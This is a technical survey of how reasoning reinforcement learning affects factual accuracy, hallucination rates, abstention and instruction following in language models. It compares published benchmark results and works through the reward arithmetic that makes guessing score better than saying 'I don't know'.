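# Negative transfer from reasoning reinforcement learning to factuality, instruction following and short tasks

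## What reasoning reinforcement learning is and how transfer is measured

Reasoning reinforcement learning trains a large language model by having it write out its reasoning and give a final answer, then rewarding it when that answer passes an automatic check. Much of the literature calls the method RLVR, for "reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards", a name that *Tulu 3* (2024) introduced. Developers use it late in training. They first train a network to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) across a vast body of text, which produces a base model, and then train the base model further so that it can answer people's questions.

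The method has worked very well on problems with checkable answers. The Chinese company DeepSeek reported in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) that during this training one of its models went from solving 15.6% of the problems on AIME 2024, an American mathematics competition for school students, to solving 77.9%. Models like this one, which write a long chain of thought before they answer, are called reasoning models.

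Several research groups have also reported losses. After this training, or when they reason at length, models may recall facts less well, answer questions they should decline for lack of knowledge, break formatting instructions, or use thousands of tokens on an easy question and still get it wrong. Researchers usually call it negative transfer when training on one kind of task lowers performance on another. The reports differ on how large the losses are, and sometimes on whether they exist. A fair part of that disagreement comes from differences in which models each group compared.

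### The training loop

DeepSeek-R1-Zero, the model behind the AIME figures above, shows the loop in its barest form. Each round starts with a question that has a known answer or a set of tests. A template instructs the model to put its reasoning between a pair of tags and its answer after them; the text between the tags is the thinking trace. The model then produces 16 separate answers to the same question, each with its own trace. A program checks the final answers. For a maths problem it matches the answer against a reference, and for a programming problem it runs the code on test cases. A right answer earns a reward of 1 and a wrong one earns 0. (DeepSeek added a second reward, of equal weight, for using the tags properly.)

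The next step depends on how each answer did relative to the others in its group. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced the rule, under the name group relative policy optimisation, or GRPO. It assigns every answer an "advantage":

A = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation

The mean and standard deviation are calculated from the rewards of all the answers to that one question, so an answer's advantage is positive if its reward is above the group's average and negative if it is below. The update then changes the model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, to make the tokens of the better answers more probable and those of the worse answers less probable. A clipping rule keeps each update small. The process then repeats with new questions. R1-Zero was trained for 10,400 steps, with 32 questions per step. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR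 for LLMs* (2026) still uses the same formula and the same reward of 1 or 0.

This loop can also affect skills that nobody rewarded. The advantage applies to the whole response, so the update moves the probability of every token in the same direction. If a response contains a false remark but ends on the right number, the update makes the false remark more likely, along with the sound steps around it.

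Easy questions also tend to drop out of training. When the answers in a group are all right or all wrong, no answer's score differs from the mean, so the model learns nothing from that question. *Reasoning Curriculum* (2025) therefore keeps only groups with at least one right and one wrong answer. *The Hidden Cost of Thinking* (2026) reports that the developers of Olmo 3, an open model family, discarded prompts that their model already passed too often. A model trained this way gets little practice at questions it could have answered straight away.

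The training objective often includes a penalty for drifting from a reference copy of the model. DeepSeek set the weight of this penalty at 0.001 and replaced the reference copy with the current model every 400 steps, while *Reasoning Curriculum* omits the penalty. Even a heavy penalty would apply only to answers to the training questions, since the training loop samples no others. The loop also doesn't test whether the model can still do other tasks, such as naming a capital city or keeping to fifty words.

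### Training routes

DeepSeek trained R1-Zero by applying reinforcement learning directly to its base model, DeepSeek-V3-Base, with no worked examples beforehand. The model was strong at maths, but its output was unpleasant to read, with English and Chinese mixed within a single trace. *Olmo 3* (2025) describes a similar family of models, Olmo 3 RL-Zero, with separate runs on maths, code, precise instruction following and general chat, and one run on a mix of them.

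The more common route begins with a cold start, which is supervised training on long worked solutions before any reinforcement learning. DeepSeek trained R1, the model it built for users, on thousands of such solutions and then with reinforcement learning. It followed this with another round of supervised training and a second round of reinforcement learning that also covered general requests. The *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025), on a family of models from Alibaba, describes a similar sequence. The Qwen team used only 3,995 questions with checkers for the reinforcement learning, and 170 steps raised the largest model's score on AIME 2024 from 70.1 to 85.1. *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models*, a survey by Hu, Gu and colleagues (2026), calls supervised training followed by reinforcement learning the dominant recipe.

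Distillation alone trains a model on another model's outputs, without the reinforcement learning loop. DeepSeek made the R1-Distill models, which appear in many studies, by fine-tuning smaller open models from the Qwen and Llama families on about 800,000 samples, most of them R1-style thinking traces with answers. The resulting models write traces much like R1's, but no program checked or rewarded their own answers during training. Distillation and a cold start can be very similar. The worked solutions in Qwen3's cold start came from an earlier reasoning model, QwQ-32B, so Qwen3's larger models went through a modest distillation before reinforcement learning.

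Researchers call the products of all these routes reasoning models, but the models can differ greatly. In *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, Huan, Li and colleagues (2025) ran a controlled comparison by training two copies of Qwen3-14B-Base on the same maths questions. One copy went through reinforcement learning on the answers, and the other through distillation, which here meant supervised training on a larger model's thinking traces. On IFEval, a benchmark of checkable instructions such as a word limit or a required closing phrase, the base model scored 69.2, the copy with reinforcement learning 70.0 and the distilled copy 42.3. In this experiment, only distillation harmed instruction following. However, the experiment covered one model size and one small, maths-only dataset, and R1-Zero does not fit the same pattern. Its IFEval score fell from the base model's 58.6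 to 46.6 under reinforcement learning alone.

### Measuring transfer

Transfer to a task is the change in score on that task between a model and the model that its training started from:

transfer = score after training − score before training

Transfer is negative when this number is below zero and the task was not part of the training. Both conditions cause problems in practice.

Instruction following is sometimes part of the training even when the headline subject is maths. *Tulu 3* rewarded its models for obeying checkable instructions as well as for solving problems, and one of the Olmo 3 RL-Zero runs trained almost entirely on instruction following. A rise on IFEval in those models is therefore what the developers trained for, rather than transfer. Similarly, DeepSeek's reasoning data included 22,000 multiple-choice science questions, so a science quiz is a familiar kind of task for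 its models.

The more common problem is choosing the wrong starting model for comparison. DeepSeek-R1 and DeepSeek-V3, the company's ordinary chat model, were both trained from V3-Base. R1 scores 83.3 on IFEval, which is slightly below V3's 86.1 but nearly 25 points above V3-Base's 58.6. Neither difference isolates the effect of reinforcement learning, because R1 also had supervised training on general requests. A cleaner comparison is between the intermediate versions before and after R1's first round of reinforcement learning. IFEval hardly changed, from 71.7 to 72.0, while the share of correct answers on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, rose from 17.8% to 28.2%.

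R1-Zero gained on SimpleQA as well, from 20.1% to 30.3%, in the same run that cost it 12 points on IFEval. One training run can thus produce positive transfer to one task and negative transfer to another. (A share of correct answers leaves open how many of the remaining answers were false and how many were honest refusals, which is a separate measurement.)

Papers in this literature often compare models that differ in more than reinforcement learning. Li and Ng (2025), in *The Hallucination Dilemma*, compare groups of models "without and with large-scale RL training" and find far more false answers in the second group. Their pairs include V3 with R1, which share a base model, but also ordinary Qwen2.5 chat models with R1-Distill models, which had no reinforcement learning of their own and instead learned from R1's traces, as Li and Ng mention. The rise in false answers may well be real, but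 it cannot be attributed to reinforcement learning from these pairs. Similarly, according to *The Hidden Cost of Thinking*, the Instruct and Think versions of Olmo 3 both went through the same supervised stage on thinking traces and then had reinforcement learning with checkable rewards, so they are not the same model before and after reasoning training, as their names suggest.

Huan and colleagues did compare each model with its own base, and they condensed the result into a Transferability Index. For each benchmark they take the relative change, (after − before) / before. They average this over a group of tasks and divide by the same average for maths:

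Transferability Index = 100 × (average relative change on the other tasks) / (average relative change on maths)

The sign of the transfer score is easy to interpret as long as maths has improved, but its size can mislead. Huan and colleagues' model trained with reinforcement learning gets +29.3 on tasks that need little reasoning, yet almost nine tenths of the underlying gain comes from a single benchmark of conversational questions, where the base model scored 10.0 and the trained one scored 28.2. Dividing by the maths gain can also mislead. The copy they distilled on answers without thinking traces gets −250.2, against −41.2 for the copy distilled on full traces. Its average score on those same tasks was higher, 29.0 against 21.1, but it had improved less at maths. A difference in points on a named benchmark is harder to misread.

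### Two comparisons that reports often mix

The comparisons so far are between a model before training and the same model after it, so the weights differ. Many studies instead keep the weights fixed and vary only how much the model thinks, either by switching thinking on or off or by changing the length of the reasoning trace. This measures the effect of test-time compute, the computation a model uses while answering.

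Qwen3 makes the test easy to run. After the reinforcement learning, the Qwen team fine-tuned its larger models on a mixture of examples with and without thinking, so that one set of weights supports both modes. *Does self-distillation improve reasoning?* (2026) explains that the software switches thinking off by placing an empty thinking block at the start of the reply, after which the model answers directly. *Diagnostic Analysis for Large Language Model Reasoning* (2026) reports such a test on Qwen3-32B with 2,417 examples. The share of exact matches was 96.1% with thinking off and 97.6% with thinking on, a small gain on a score already near its maximum. This comparison measures the effect of thinking. It can't show what reinforcement learning did to Qwen3-32B, because both figures come from weights that had already been through it.

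For the same reason, a model with thinking turned off is not equivalent to the model before training. Qwen3 differs even more because the fine-tuning for its non-thinking mode included instruction following, translation and role-play. If Qwen3 follows a format better with thinking off, the reasoning trace may have interfered, or the extra examples may have improved the non-thinking mode. Some models can't be tested this way. Qwen3-4B-Thinking-2507, a later release, has no switch, according to *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs* (2026), so comparing it with a non-thinking counterpart requires a model with different weights.

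The two comparisons can point in opposite directions. The scores below are invented.

| Untrained task | Before training | After training, thinking off | After training, thinking on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task A | 60 | 48 | 55 |
| Task B | 40 | 54 | 50 |

On task A, the finished model with thinking on scores 5 points lower than the model it was trained from. This is the sum of a 12-point loss with thinking off and a 7-point gain from turning thinking on. Someone who tested only the finished model would see just the 7-point gain and might report that reasoning helps. On task B, the finished model with thinking off scores 14 points higher than its parent, and turning thinking on lowers the score by 4, leaving a gain of 10. A claim that "reasoning hurts" some skill could refer to the overall change, the change with thinking off, or the effect of turning thinking on.

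### Two readings of what the training builds

On the general-engine reading, reasoning reinforcement learning teaches skills that are useful for any task or goal. A model that has learned to plan, check and backtrack on maths problems should then use the same skills to answer a question about history or a request for exactly three sentences.

Under the heuristics interpretation, training builds habits tied to the kinds of task the model was rewarded on. These habits should help on new tasks that resemble the training tasks, but may be useless or harmful on others.

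Uneven transfer is relevant to choosing between the two readings because they imply different results on untrained tasks. If the training builds a general reasoning ability, gains should spread widely, and losses should be rare or have a separate cause such as forgetting, where changes to the weights make the model lose an earlier skill. If the training builds habits, gains and losses should depend on how closely each task resembles the rewarded ones.

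## Hallucination rates before and after reasoning training

A language model "hallucinates" when it presents something false as fact. The best-known evidence that newer reasoning models may do this more often comes from OpenAI's system card for o3 and the smaller o4-mini, two reasoning models released in April 2025 (OpenAI, 2025). A system card is a developer's report on its safety tests. OpenAI compared both models with o1, an earlier reasoning model, on SimpleQA and on PersonQA, a set of questions about publicly available facts on people.

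o3 answered more questions correctly than o1 on both PersonQA and SimpleQA, but it also had a higher hallucination rate on both, about twice as high on PersonQA. On PersonQA, o1 answered 47% of the questions correctly and had a hallucination rate of 16%, compared with 59% and 33% for o3 and 36% and 48% for o4-mini. On SimpleQA, o1 answered 47% correctly and had a hallucination rate of 44%, compared with 49% and 51% for o3 and 20% and 79% for o4-mini.

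### The extra answers

The card doesn't report how often the models abstained, or declined to answer. It describes both benchmarks as measuring accuracy on attempted answers, but then right and wrong answers would add up to 100%, and for o1 on PersonQA they add up to 63%. The figures make more sense as shares of all questions, with abstentions as the remainder, and the arithmetic below assumes this.

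If this assumption holds, o1 attempted 63% of the PersonQA questions and o3 attempted 92%. The share of attempts that were wrong rose from 25% to 36%. As a share of all questions, attempts rose by 29 percentage points, with right answers up 12 points and wrong answers up 17. These are net changes, since o3 may also have missed some questions that o1 got right. If o3 is treated as o1 plus some additional answers, nearly 60% of the additional answers were wrong.

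Whether o3 is worse than o1 depends on how much harm a false answer does. If only right answers count, o3 is better. If each false answer cancels out one right answer, o1 scores 31 points and o3 scores 26. The two models tie when a false answer does about 70% as much harm as a right answer does good.

The change on SimpleQA was much smaller. o1 already attempted 91% of the questions, so abstention could not fall much further. o3 attempted practically all of them, and the share of attempts that were wrong rose from 48% to 51%.

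OpenAI's explanation was that o3 "tends to make more claims overall", so it makes more accurate claims and more inaccurate ones. This is consistent with the figures, because if o1 had been declining the questions it was least likely to get right, a model that answered them too would be wrong more often per attempt. OpenAI attributed o4-mini's results to its size, since smaller models have less world knowledge, and said more research was needed to find the cause of the difference between o1 and o3.

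These results don't isolate the effect of reinforcement learning. OpenAI had already trained o1 with large-scale reinforcement learning on chains of thought, so the card compares one reasoning model with a later one. It gives no score for either model before that training, and the two may also differ in their base models and data.

### Three denominators

A hallucination rate can mean at least three things, depending on what the number of false answers is divided by. The table calculates all three from OpenAI's PersonQA figures, again treating the remainder as abstentions.

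| PersonQA | o1 | o3 | o4-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right, share of all questions | 47% | 59% | 36% |
| Abstained (assumed) | 37% | 8% | 16% |
| Wrong, share of all questions | 16% | 33% | 48% |
| Wrong, share of attempts | 25% | 36% | 57% |
| Wrong, share of all answers that were not correct | 30% | 80% | 75% |

o4-mini is the worst of the three models by the first two rates, but o3 is the worst by the last, because it declined only about a fifth of the questions it didn't answer correctly, while o4-mini declined a quarter. The last rate measures how often a model gives a false answer when it doesn't have a right one, regardless of how much it knows. It also shows a much larger increase from o1 to o3, from 30% to 80%, compared with 16% to 33% in OpenAI's own figures. Rates from different benchmarks can be compared only if they use the same denominator.

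Some studies report only accuracy. An honest "I don't know" then counts as a failure, exactly like a false answer.

### Results by training route

One such study, *Are Reasoning Models More Prone to Hallucination?* (Yao, Liu and colleagues, 2025), makes the widest comparison of training routes. It tested twelve released reasoning models against non-reasoning counterparts on SimpleQA and on TriviaQA, an older and easier set of trivia questions. TriviaQA normally comes with Wikipedia excerpts, which the researchers left out so that the models had to answer from memory. Another model, Qwen3-32B with thinking on, marked the answers. The table gives the percentage of correct answers, first for the comparison model and then for the reasoning model.

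| Route | Models compared | SimpleQA | TriviaQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cold start, then reinforcement learning | DeepSeek-V3 → DeepSeek-R1 | 23.8 → 28.5 | 76.8 → 79.0 |
| | Qwen3-32B, thinking off → on | 5.8 → 6.7 | 61.1 → 65.1 |
| | GLM-4-9B → GLM-4-Z1-9B | 3.5 → 4.5 | 48.2 → 50.6 |
| | GLM-4-32B-Base → GLM-4-Z1-32B | 8.4 → 9.0 | 68.1 → 70.8 |
| Reinforcement learning alone | MiMo-7B-Base → MiMo-7B-RL-Zero | 4.9 → 1.8 | 45.4 → 15.5 |
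| | Qwen2.5-7B → DeepMath-Zero | 5.3 → 5.9 | 54.5 → 34.4 |
| | Qwen2.5-32B → DAPO-Qwen-32B | 9.7 → 5.9 | 64.1 → 58.5 |
| Distillation alone | Qwen2.5-14B → R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 5.1 → 5.2 | 64.3 → 58.6 |
| | Qwen2.5-32B → R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 9.7 → 7.4 | 64.1 → 63.0 |
| | Llama-3.1-8B → R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 7.2 → 3.9 | 63.2 → 47.2 |
| | Llama-3.3-70B → R1-Distill-Llama-70B | 21.9 → 16.9 | 74.1 → 75.2 |
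| | Qwen3-14B-Base → Qwen3-14B | 7.8 → 5.2 | 60.6 → 62.3 |

All four models that had a cold start followed by reinforcement learning scored better than their counterparts on both tests. Among the models trained with reinforcement learning alone, five of six scores fell, with large drops on TriviaQA for the two smallest models. The five distilled models had mixed results on the individual tests, but each model's average across the two tests fell, by 0.4 to 9.6 points. Yao and colleagues conclude that the full sequence generally reduces hallucination and that either stage alone tends to increase it.

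The table doesn't support a conclusion that strong. Accuracy can fall because a model makes more false claims, declines to answer more often or fails to finish its answers, and the scores don't distinguish between these causes.

The comparisons are also weakest for the group of models that improved. DeepSeek-R1 is compared with DeepSeek-V3, which was trained from the same base model but isn't the model R1 started from. The Qwen3-32B row compares the same weights with and without thinking, so it doesn't show the effect of reasoning training. GLM-4-Z1-9B is compared with GLM-4-9B, a chat model, because the developers hadn't released its base model. Only GLM-4-Z1-32B is compared with its own base model, and it scores 0.6 points higher on SimpleQA and 2.7 points higher on TriviaQA.

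The study compares the models trained by reinforcement learning alone with the models they started from, so their losses are its best evidence that this training can damage factual answers. Yao and colleagues suspect that the instability of reinforcement learning caused the losses. But DeepSeek also trained R1-Zero without a cold start, and R1-Zero's share of correct SimpleQA answers rose by ten points. R1-Zero is far larger than any of the three models in the table, and DeepSeek trained it on its own set of questions. Either difference might explain the contrast. Yao and colleagues worked only with models that others had released, and they acknowledge that a proper test would require running the training themselves with the data and the number of updates held fixed.

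### Loops, mismatches and misplaced confidence

To find out how the models went wrong, Yao and colleagues collected incorrect answers from one model per training route and had Qwen3-32B check them for two faults. The first is "flaw repetition", in which the model repeats the same mistaken thought in slightly different words, sometimes until it reaches its length limit. When asked for a line of dialogue from a television series, DeepMath-Zero repeatedly wrote near-identical versions of an invented quotation and never gave an answer. The second is "think-answer mismatch", in which the final answer departs from the reasoning before it. One distilled model concluded in its thinking trace that Freddie Keppard founded a jazz band, but then answered Fred Hager.

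Flaw repetition appeared in 17.8% of DeepMath-Zero's wrong answers on SimpleQA and 14.7% on TriviaQA, compared with 9.7% and 17.9% for the distilled model. GLM-4-Z1-32B, which had both training stages, showed it in under 6% of its wrong answers on either test. Mismatches were rarer, at 4.6% and 4.3% for DeepMath-Zero and between 1.0% and 1.7% for the other two models. The ordinary Qwen2.5 models the researchers checked showed neither fault.

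These faults explain only part of the losses. DeepMath-Zero missed about 66% of the TriviaQA questions, and at most 19% of those misses involved either fault. Even if the model would otherwise have answered all of those questions correctly, they would account for only about 12 of the 20 points it lost. Flaw repetition is also hard to classify as hallucination, because a model that loops until it reaches its length limit may never give the user a false answer, or any answer at all. It probably needs a different remedy from false claims.

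Yao and colleagues then tested whether the models' confidence still matched their accuracy. They asked each model every TriviaQA question ten times, took the most common answer, and used the share of runs that gave it as the model's confidence. A well-calibrated model is right about 70% of the time when seven runs in ten agree. The expected calibration error is the average gap between confidence and accuracy, so lower is better.

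Calibration error rose from 0.114 to 0.156 for DeepMath-Zero and from 0.110 to 0.183 for the distilled Qwen3-14B. It changed little for R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, from 0.112 to 0.127, and fell from 0.146 to 0.120 for GLM-4-Z1-32B. The directions of these changes match the accuracy results. But GLM-4-Z1-32B, whose calibration improved, ended with almost the same error as R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, whose calibration supposedly worsened, so these four models are weak evidence of a pattern.

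The last experiment used probes, small classifiers trained on a model's internal activity, to predict from the end of the question whether the model would answer correctly. If a probe succeeds, that activity still contains information about whether the model can answer correctly, even when its answers don't reflect it. Yao and colleagues report that probes did worse on models trained with only one of the two stages, and infer that these models had partly lost that information.

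This result should be set aside. Nine of the ten reported probe accuracies are identical, to the decimal, to the same models' TriviaQA scores, which suggests that the wrong numbers went into the table. The reported probe accuracy for MiMo-7B-RL-Zero is 15.5%, but given that model's TriviaQA score, a probe that always predicted "wrong" would be right about 84% of the time.

In their more useful check, for forgetting, they measured how far each model's weights had moved from the base model's, since bigger changes might overwrite more knowledge. The size of the change alone doesn't predict how much knowledge a model loses. Within the Qwen2.5 family, DeepMath-Zero's weights moved on average about an eightieth as far as those of R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, yet it lost 20 points on TriviaQA while the distilled model lost 6.

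### Opposite results for DeepSeek-R1

Li and Ng reach a much more pessimistic conclusion from six pairs of models, including the same R1 and V3 pair. They used TruthfulQA, 817 questions that test whether models repeat common misconceptions; HalluQA, 450 questions in Chinese; and HaluEval-QA, 10,000 items in which the model picks the factually correct answer from two candidates.

R1 did worse than V3 on all three benchmarks. It answered truthfully on 45.2% of TruthfulQA questions and 51.1% of HalluQA questions, compared with 53.0% and 59.1% for V3. On HaluEval-QA, R1 picked the correct answer 51.8% of the time, compared with 70.6% for V3. By contrast, Yao and colleagues found that R1 scored 4.7 points higher than V3 on SimpleQA and 2.2 points higher on TriviaQA.

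Both results can be true because the benchmarks measure different things. SimpleQA and TriviaQA mostly test whether a model can produce a fact, and Yao and colleagues gave credit only for correct answers. TruthfulQA and HalluQA test whether a model avoids saying something false, and Li and Ng had a judge model decide whether each answer was truthful. An honest "I don't know" isn't false, so it should lose few points under Li and Ng's scoring, but it always fails under accuracy scoring. A model that declines less often can therefore gain on one kind of measure and lose on the other, as o3 did within PersonQA. Neither study reports how often R1 and V3 abstained, so this explanation is plausible but unconfirmed.

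HaluEval-QA asks the model to choose between two answers, so random guessing would score 50%. Li and Ng report 38.4% for the chat model Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and 11.6% for R1-Distill-Qwen-7B. Models that had only become less factual would drift towards 50%, and a model would have to know the right answer fairly often to miss it 88% of the time. A more likely cause is that many responses contained no readable choice, perhaps because they broke off early or ignored the required answer tags. If so, Li and Ng are counting some format failures as hallucinations.

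They also manually reviewed 200 HaluEval-QA items that V3 got right and R1 got wrong. Most of the errors came from a mistaken step in the reasoning. The next most common type was sound reasoning followed by a wrong answer, which closely resembles the mismatch that Yao and colleagues describe. In a smaller group, R1 found information that pointed to the right answer but then reasoned its way to a wrong one. The sample leaves out questions that R1 got right and V3 got wrong, so it helps explain R1's errors but doesn't show whether R1 is worse overall.

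The largest losses are in the distilled models, which make up four of the six pairs and had no reinforcement learning of their own. R1-Distill-Llama-8B answered 8.8% of TruthfulQA questions truthfully, compared with 26.4% for the ordinary Llama chat model. Yao and colleagues likewise found that the same distilled model scored 16 points lower on TriviaQA than its base. Both studies suggest that distillation into small models can harm factuality. They provide much less evidence about reinforcement learning, although Li and Ng treat it as the main cause and offer a theoretical argument about rewarding only the final answer.

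Their own results include a counterexample. OpenAI's o1 beat GPT-4o, the company's ordinary chat model at the time, on all three benchmarks, with scores of 62.4% to 59.0% on TruthfulQA, 70.2% to 62.6% on HaluEval-QA and 56.0% to 53.1% on HalluQA. This pair isn't among the six they used to show the harm. OpenAI hasn't published how the two models are related, so the comparison is no cleaner than the others.

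### Frontier models in late 2026

All of these models are old by now, and newer ones vary enormously in how often they make false claims. The most useful current record comes from Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models independently. Artificial Analysis (2025) launched a benchmark called AA-Omniscience in November 2025, with questions from fields such as law, health, business and software engineering. It calculates the hallucination rate with the narrowest of the three denominators:

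hallucination rate = wrong answers / (wrong answers + partial answers + questions not attempted)

This fraction excludes correct answers. A separate index from −100 to 100 adds a point for each right answer, subtracts one for each wrong answer and leaves abstentions at zero. At first, only four of 40 models scored above zero, and Google's Gemini 3 Pro led with 13, according to The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark*. By early September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra led with 44, according to Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* page.

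Artificial Analysis has since replaced the original 6,000 questions with a harder set of 3,000, dropping those that too many models could answer. The current figures come from both versions, so only rows that use the same question set are directly comparable.

| Model and setting | Question set | Hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon, high | new (v1.1) | 4% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon, high | new (v1.1) | 11% |
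| Claude Fable 5.1, max | new (v1.1) | about 69% |
| GPT-6 Astra, max | original | 51% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, max | original | 92% |

The two Gemini figures come from Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, and the OpenAI figures come from a September post by Artificial Analysis (2026). The rate for Anthropic's Fable 5.1 is calculated from two other published numbers. The model answered 68% of the questions correctly and had a net score (percentage correct minus percentage wrong) of 46, so it must have answered about 22% wrongly. That is 69% of the questions it didn't answer correctly, give or take four points for rounding.

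Fable 5.1 had the highest accuracy on the benchmark and a hallucination rate of 69%, though it gave false answers to only about one question in five. The rate is high because the model declined to answer, or answered only in part, just 10% of the time.

Argon's hallucination rate was 4%, but it can't have answered more than about half of the questions correctly, because its net score isn't among the top three, the lowest of which is 46. It abstained or gave a partial answer on nearly all the questions it didn't get right. A model can also have a very low rate while knowing very little. In early September, MiniCPM5-1B, a tiny model running without reasoning, had the lowest rate on the original question set, at 1%.

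Gemini 4 Carbon offers a fairer comparison with Fable 5.1, because it has the highest net score, 54. That score and its 11% hallucination rate imply that Carbon answered about 59% of the questions correctly and 5% wrongly, and left the rest unanswered or partly answered. Fable 5.1's share of correct answers is 9 points higher, but its share of wrong answers is 17 points higher. The trade-off is similar to the one between o1 and o3 on PersonQA, and the choice again depends on how much harm a false answer does. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* gives accuracy twice the weight of avoiding hallucination in its overall model ranking, which favours the model that guesses.

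The drop in hallucination rate from GPT-5.6 Sol to GPT-6 Astra is harder to explain by a change in willingness to answer alone. Astra's hallucination rate was 41 points lower at maximum effort, while its accuracy was 4 points higher. If it had only declined more questions, its accuracy should have stayed level or fallen. Like o1 and o3, both are released models with no published score from before their reasoning training, so the improvement can't be attributed to any one stage of that training. But it is evidence against the idea that developers must accept more false answers to get a stronger reasoning model.

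## Why rewarding only correct answers discourages "I don't know"

A model that is unsure of an answer can guess or abstain, and the scoring rule determines which of the two earns more. Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, a wrong answer costs c points and an abstention earns 0. If the model's best guess has a probability p of being right, guessing earns on average

p × 1 − (1 − p) × c = p(1 + c) − c

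This is more than the 0 points for abstaining whenever

p > c / (1 + c)

When a correct answer earns one point and "I don't know" earns zero, a three-point penalty for wrong answers makes guessing worthwhile only if the chance of being right is above 75%. With a one-point penalty, the threshold is 50%. With no penalty, a guess with any chance of being right has a higher expected score than "I don't know".

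Reasoning reinforcement learning usually gives a reward of 1 for a right final answer and 0 for anything else, so c, the penalty for a wrong answer, is 0. It is also 0 for any benchmark that reports only accuracy. The AA-Omniscience index subtracts a point for each wrong answer, so its c is 1. About 41% of o3's extra attempts on PersonQA were right, so those attempts raise the score when c is 0 and lower it when c is 1.

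### One update on a hard question

A single GRPO update shows how training moves a model towards guessing. Suppose a model answers a hard question eight times. One answer is a lucky guess that happens to be right, four are wrong, and three are "I don't know". The rewards are one 1 and seven 0s, with a mean of 0.125 and a standard deviation of 0.331, so the advantages are:

right answer: (1 − 0.125) / 0.331 ≈ +2.65

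every other answer: (0 − 0.125) / 0.331 ≈ −0.38

The update penalizes each "I don't know" exactly as much as each wrong answer. The table compares this reward with one that subtracts a point for a wrong answer.

| Response | Number | Advantage if a wrong answer earns 0 | Advantage if a wrong answer earns −1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right guess | 1 | +2.65 | +1.98 |
| Wrong guess | 4 | −0.38 | −0.90 |
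| "I don't know" | 3 | −0.38 | +0.54 |
| Average of the five guesses | | +0.23 | −0.32 |

Under the usual reward, the five guesses have a positive average advantage even though four of them are wrong. The penalty makes their average advantage negative, because a one-in-five chance of being right is below the 50% threshold.

The usual reward can never favour an abstention. If any other answer in the group is right, the abstention's advantage is negative. If none is, all eight rewards are equal and the model learns nothing from the group. With the one-point penalty for wrong answers, each abstention in a group of five wrong answers and three abstentions gets an advantage of about +1.29.

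This arithmetic applies only to questions in the training set, and only if the model sometimes abstains on them. Maths training can reduce abstention on questions about people or history only if the habit of always answering spreads from maths to those subjects, which has to be tested by experiment.

### Li and Ng's three theorems

Li and Ng explain hallucination differently, using three theorems about training with a reward of 1 or 0. None of the theorems covers abstention or shows that this training makes false answers more likely.

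Each update uses sampled answers to estimate the gradient, which is how to change the weights to earn more reward. In one theorem, Li and Ng show that the variance of this estimate is proportional to p(1 − p), where p is the model's chance of producing a right answer. This variance is low when p is small, since p(1 − p) falls from 0.25 when p is 0.5 to about 0.01 when p is 0.01. Li and Ng's conclusion that the variance is "extremely high" when p is small therefore contradicts their own formula. The spread does grow relative to the average gradient, and this ratio, √((1 − p) / p), rises from 1 to about 10 over the same range. Their proof ends with this weaker claim.

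The weaker claim describes a real difficulty, because a model that rarely succeeds gets no signal most of the time and then a large update. (The same expression gives the advantage of a right answer in GRPO. With one success in eight, it equals √7, which is the 2.65 above.) But noisy updates could make a model worse at maths or more likely to abstain, as well as more likely to make things up.

In another theorem, Li and Ng state that training forces a model to keep the entropy of its answers, a measure of their variety, above some minimum. They say this variety increases the risk of false answers. Their proof gets the minimum by assuming that the model gives every untried answer at least a small probability, which the reward does not require. A model that always gives the same right answer has an entropy of zero and earns the maximum reward.

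The remaining theorem concerns a model that always gives the same wrong answer. Its reward is always 0, so the gradient is zero and training can't correct it. This shows that training would stall if a model reached that state, but not that training moves models there. In the worked update above, wrong answers lose probability as soon as a right one appears. A model that always abstains is stuck in the same way. Unlike the guessing threshold, the theorem therefore can't explain why a model would go from abstaining to guessing.

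### Abstention before and after training

Shi, Zhao and Song (2025), in *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning*, tested whether the habit of answering carries over to other questions. They trained four small models by reinforcement learning on about 40,000 competition maths problems and measured how often the models abstained before and after. Two were base models (Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B) and two were chat models (Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct). Every question came with an instruction to reply "I don't know" if the model didn't know the answer. Errors and refusals both earned 0, so a guess with any chance of being correct had a higher expected reward than "I don't know".

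The tests used three sets of unanswerable questions:

- 600 maths word problems from a set called UMWP
- 1,032 factual questions from a set called SelfAware, such as where all aliens are located
- 246 competition problems that OpenAI's o3-mini had made unanswerable, for instance by deleting a condition, and that people had then checked

All four models refused less often on all three sets after training. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct refused 30% of the UMWP problems before training and 8% after. Nine of the twelve refusal rates after training were 2% or lower. The fall on SelfAware is the most informative, because its questions are unrelated to maths.

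This is much better evidence about reinforcement learning than the comparisons between released models, since Shi and colleagues ran the training themselves and compared each model with its own starting point. But the models seldom refused even before training, at average rates between 0 and 20%, so there was little refusal for the training to remove. Shi and colleagues also counted only the exact phrase "I don't know", in the required answer box, as a refusal. They counted a model that pointed out the missing condition in its own words as hallucinating, so part of the drop in refusals could be a failure to follow the instruction about wording.

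*AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) also found a loss, using a looser definition of abstention. It combines 20 datasets with more than 35,000 questions that a model shouldn't answer outright. Some have no known answer, some rest on a false assumption, and some omit a necessary detail, such as a dog's weight in a question about how much medicine to give it. A response counts as an abstention if it expresses uncertainty or points out the problem in any words. A judge model decides which responses qualify, and its decisions matched human labels on 88% of a sample.

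Kirichenko and colleagues tested the copies of Tulu 3 that its developers published after each stage of training. Abstention mostly improved during supervised training and training on preferences between answers, then got worse after reinforcement learning with checkable rewards. That last stage included instruction following as well as maths, so the result points to reinforcement learning in general rather than maths training in particular.

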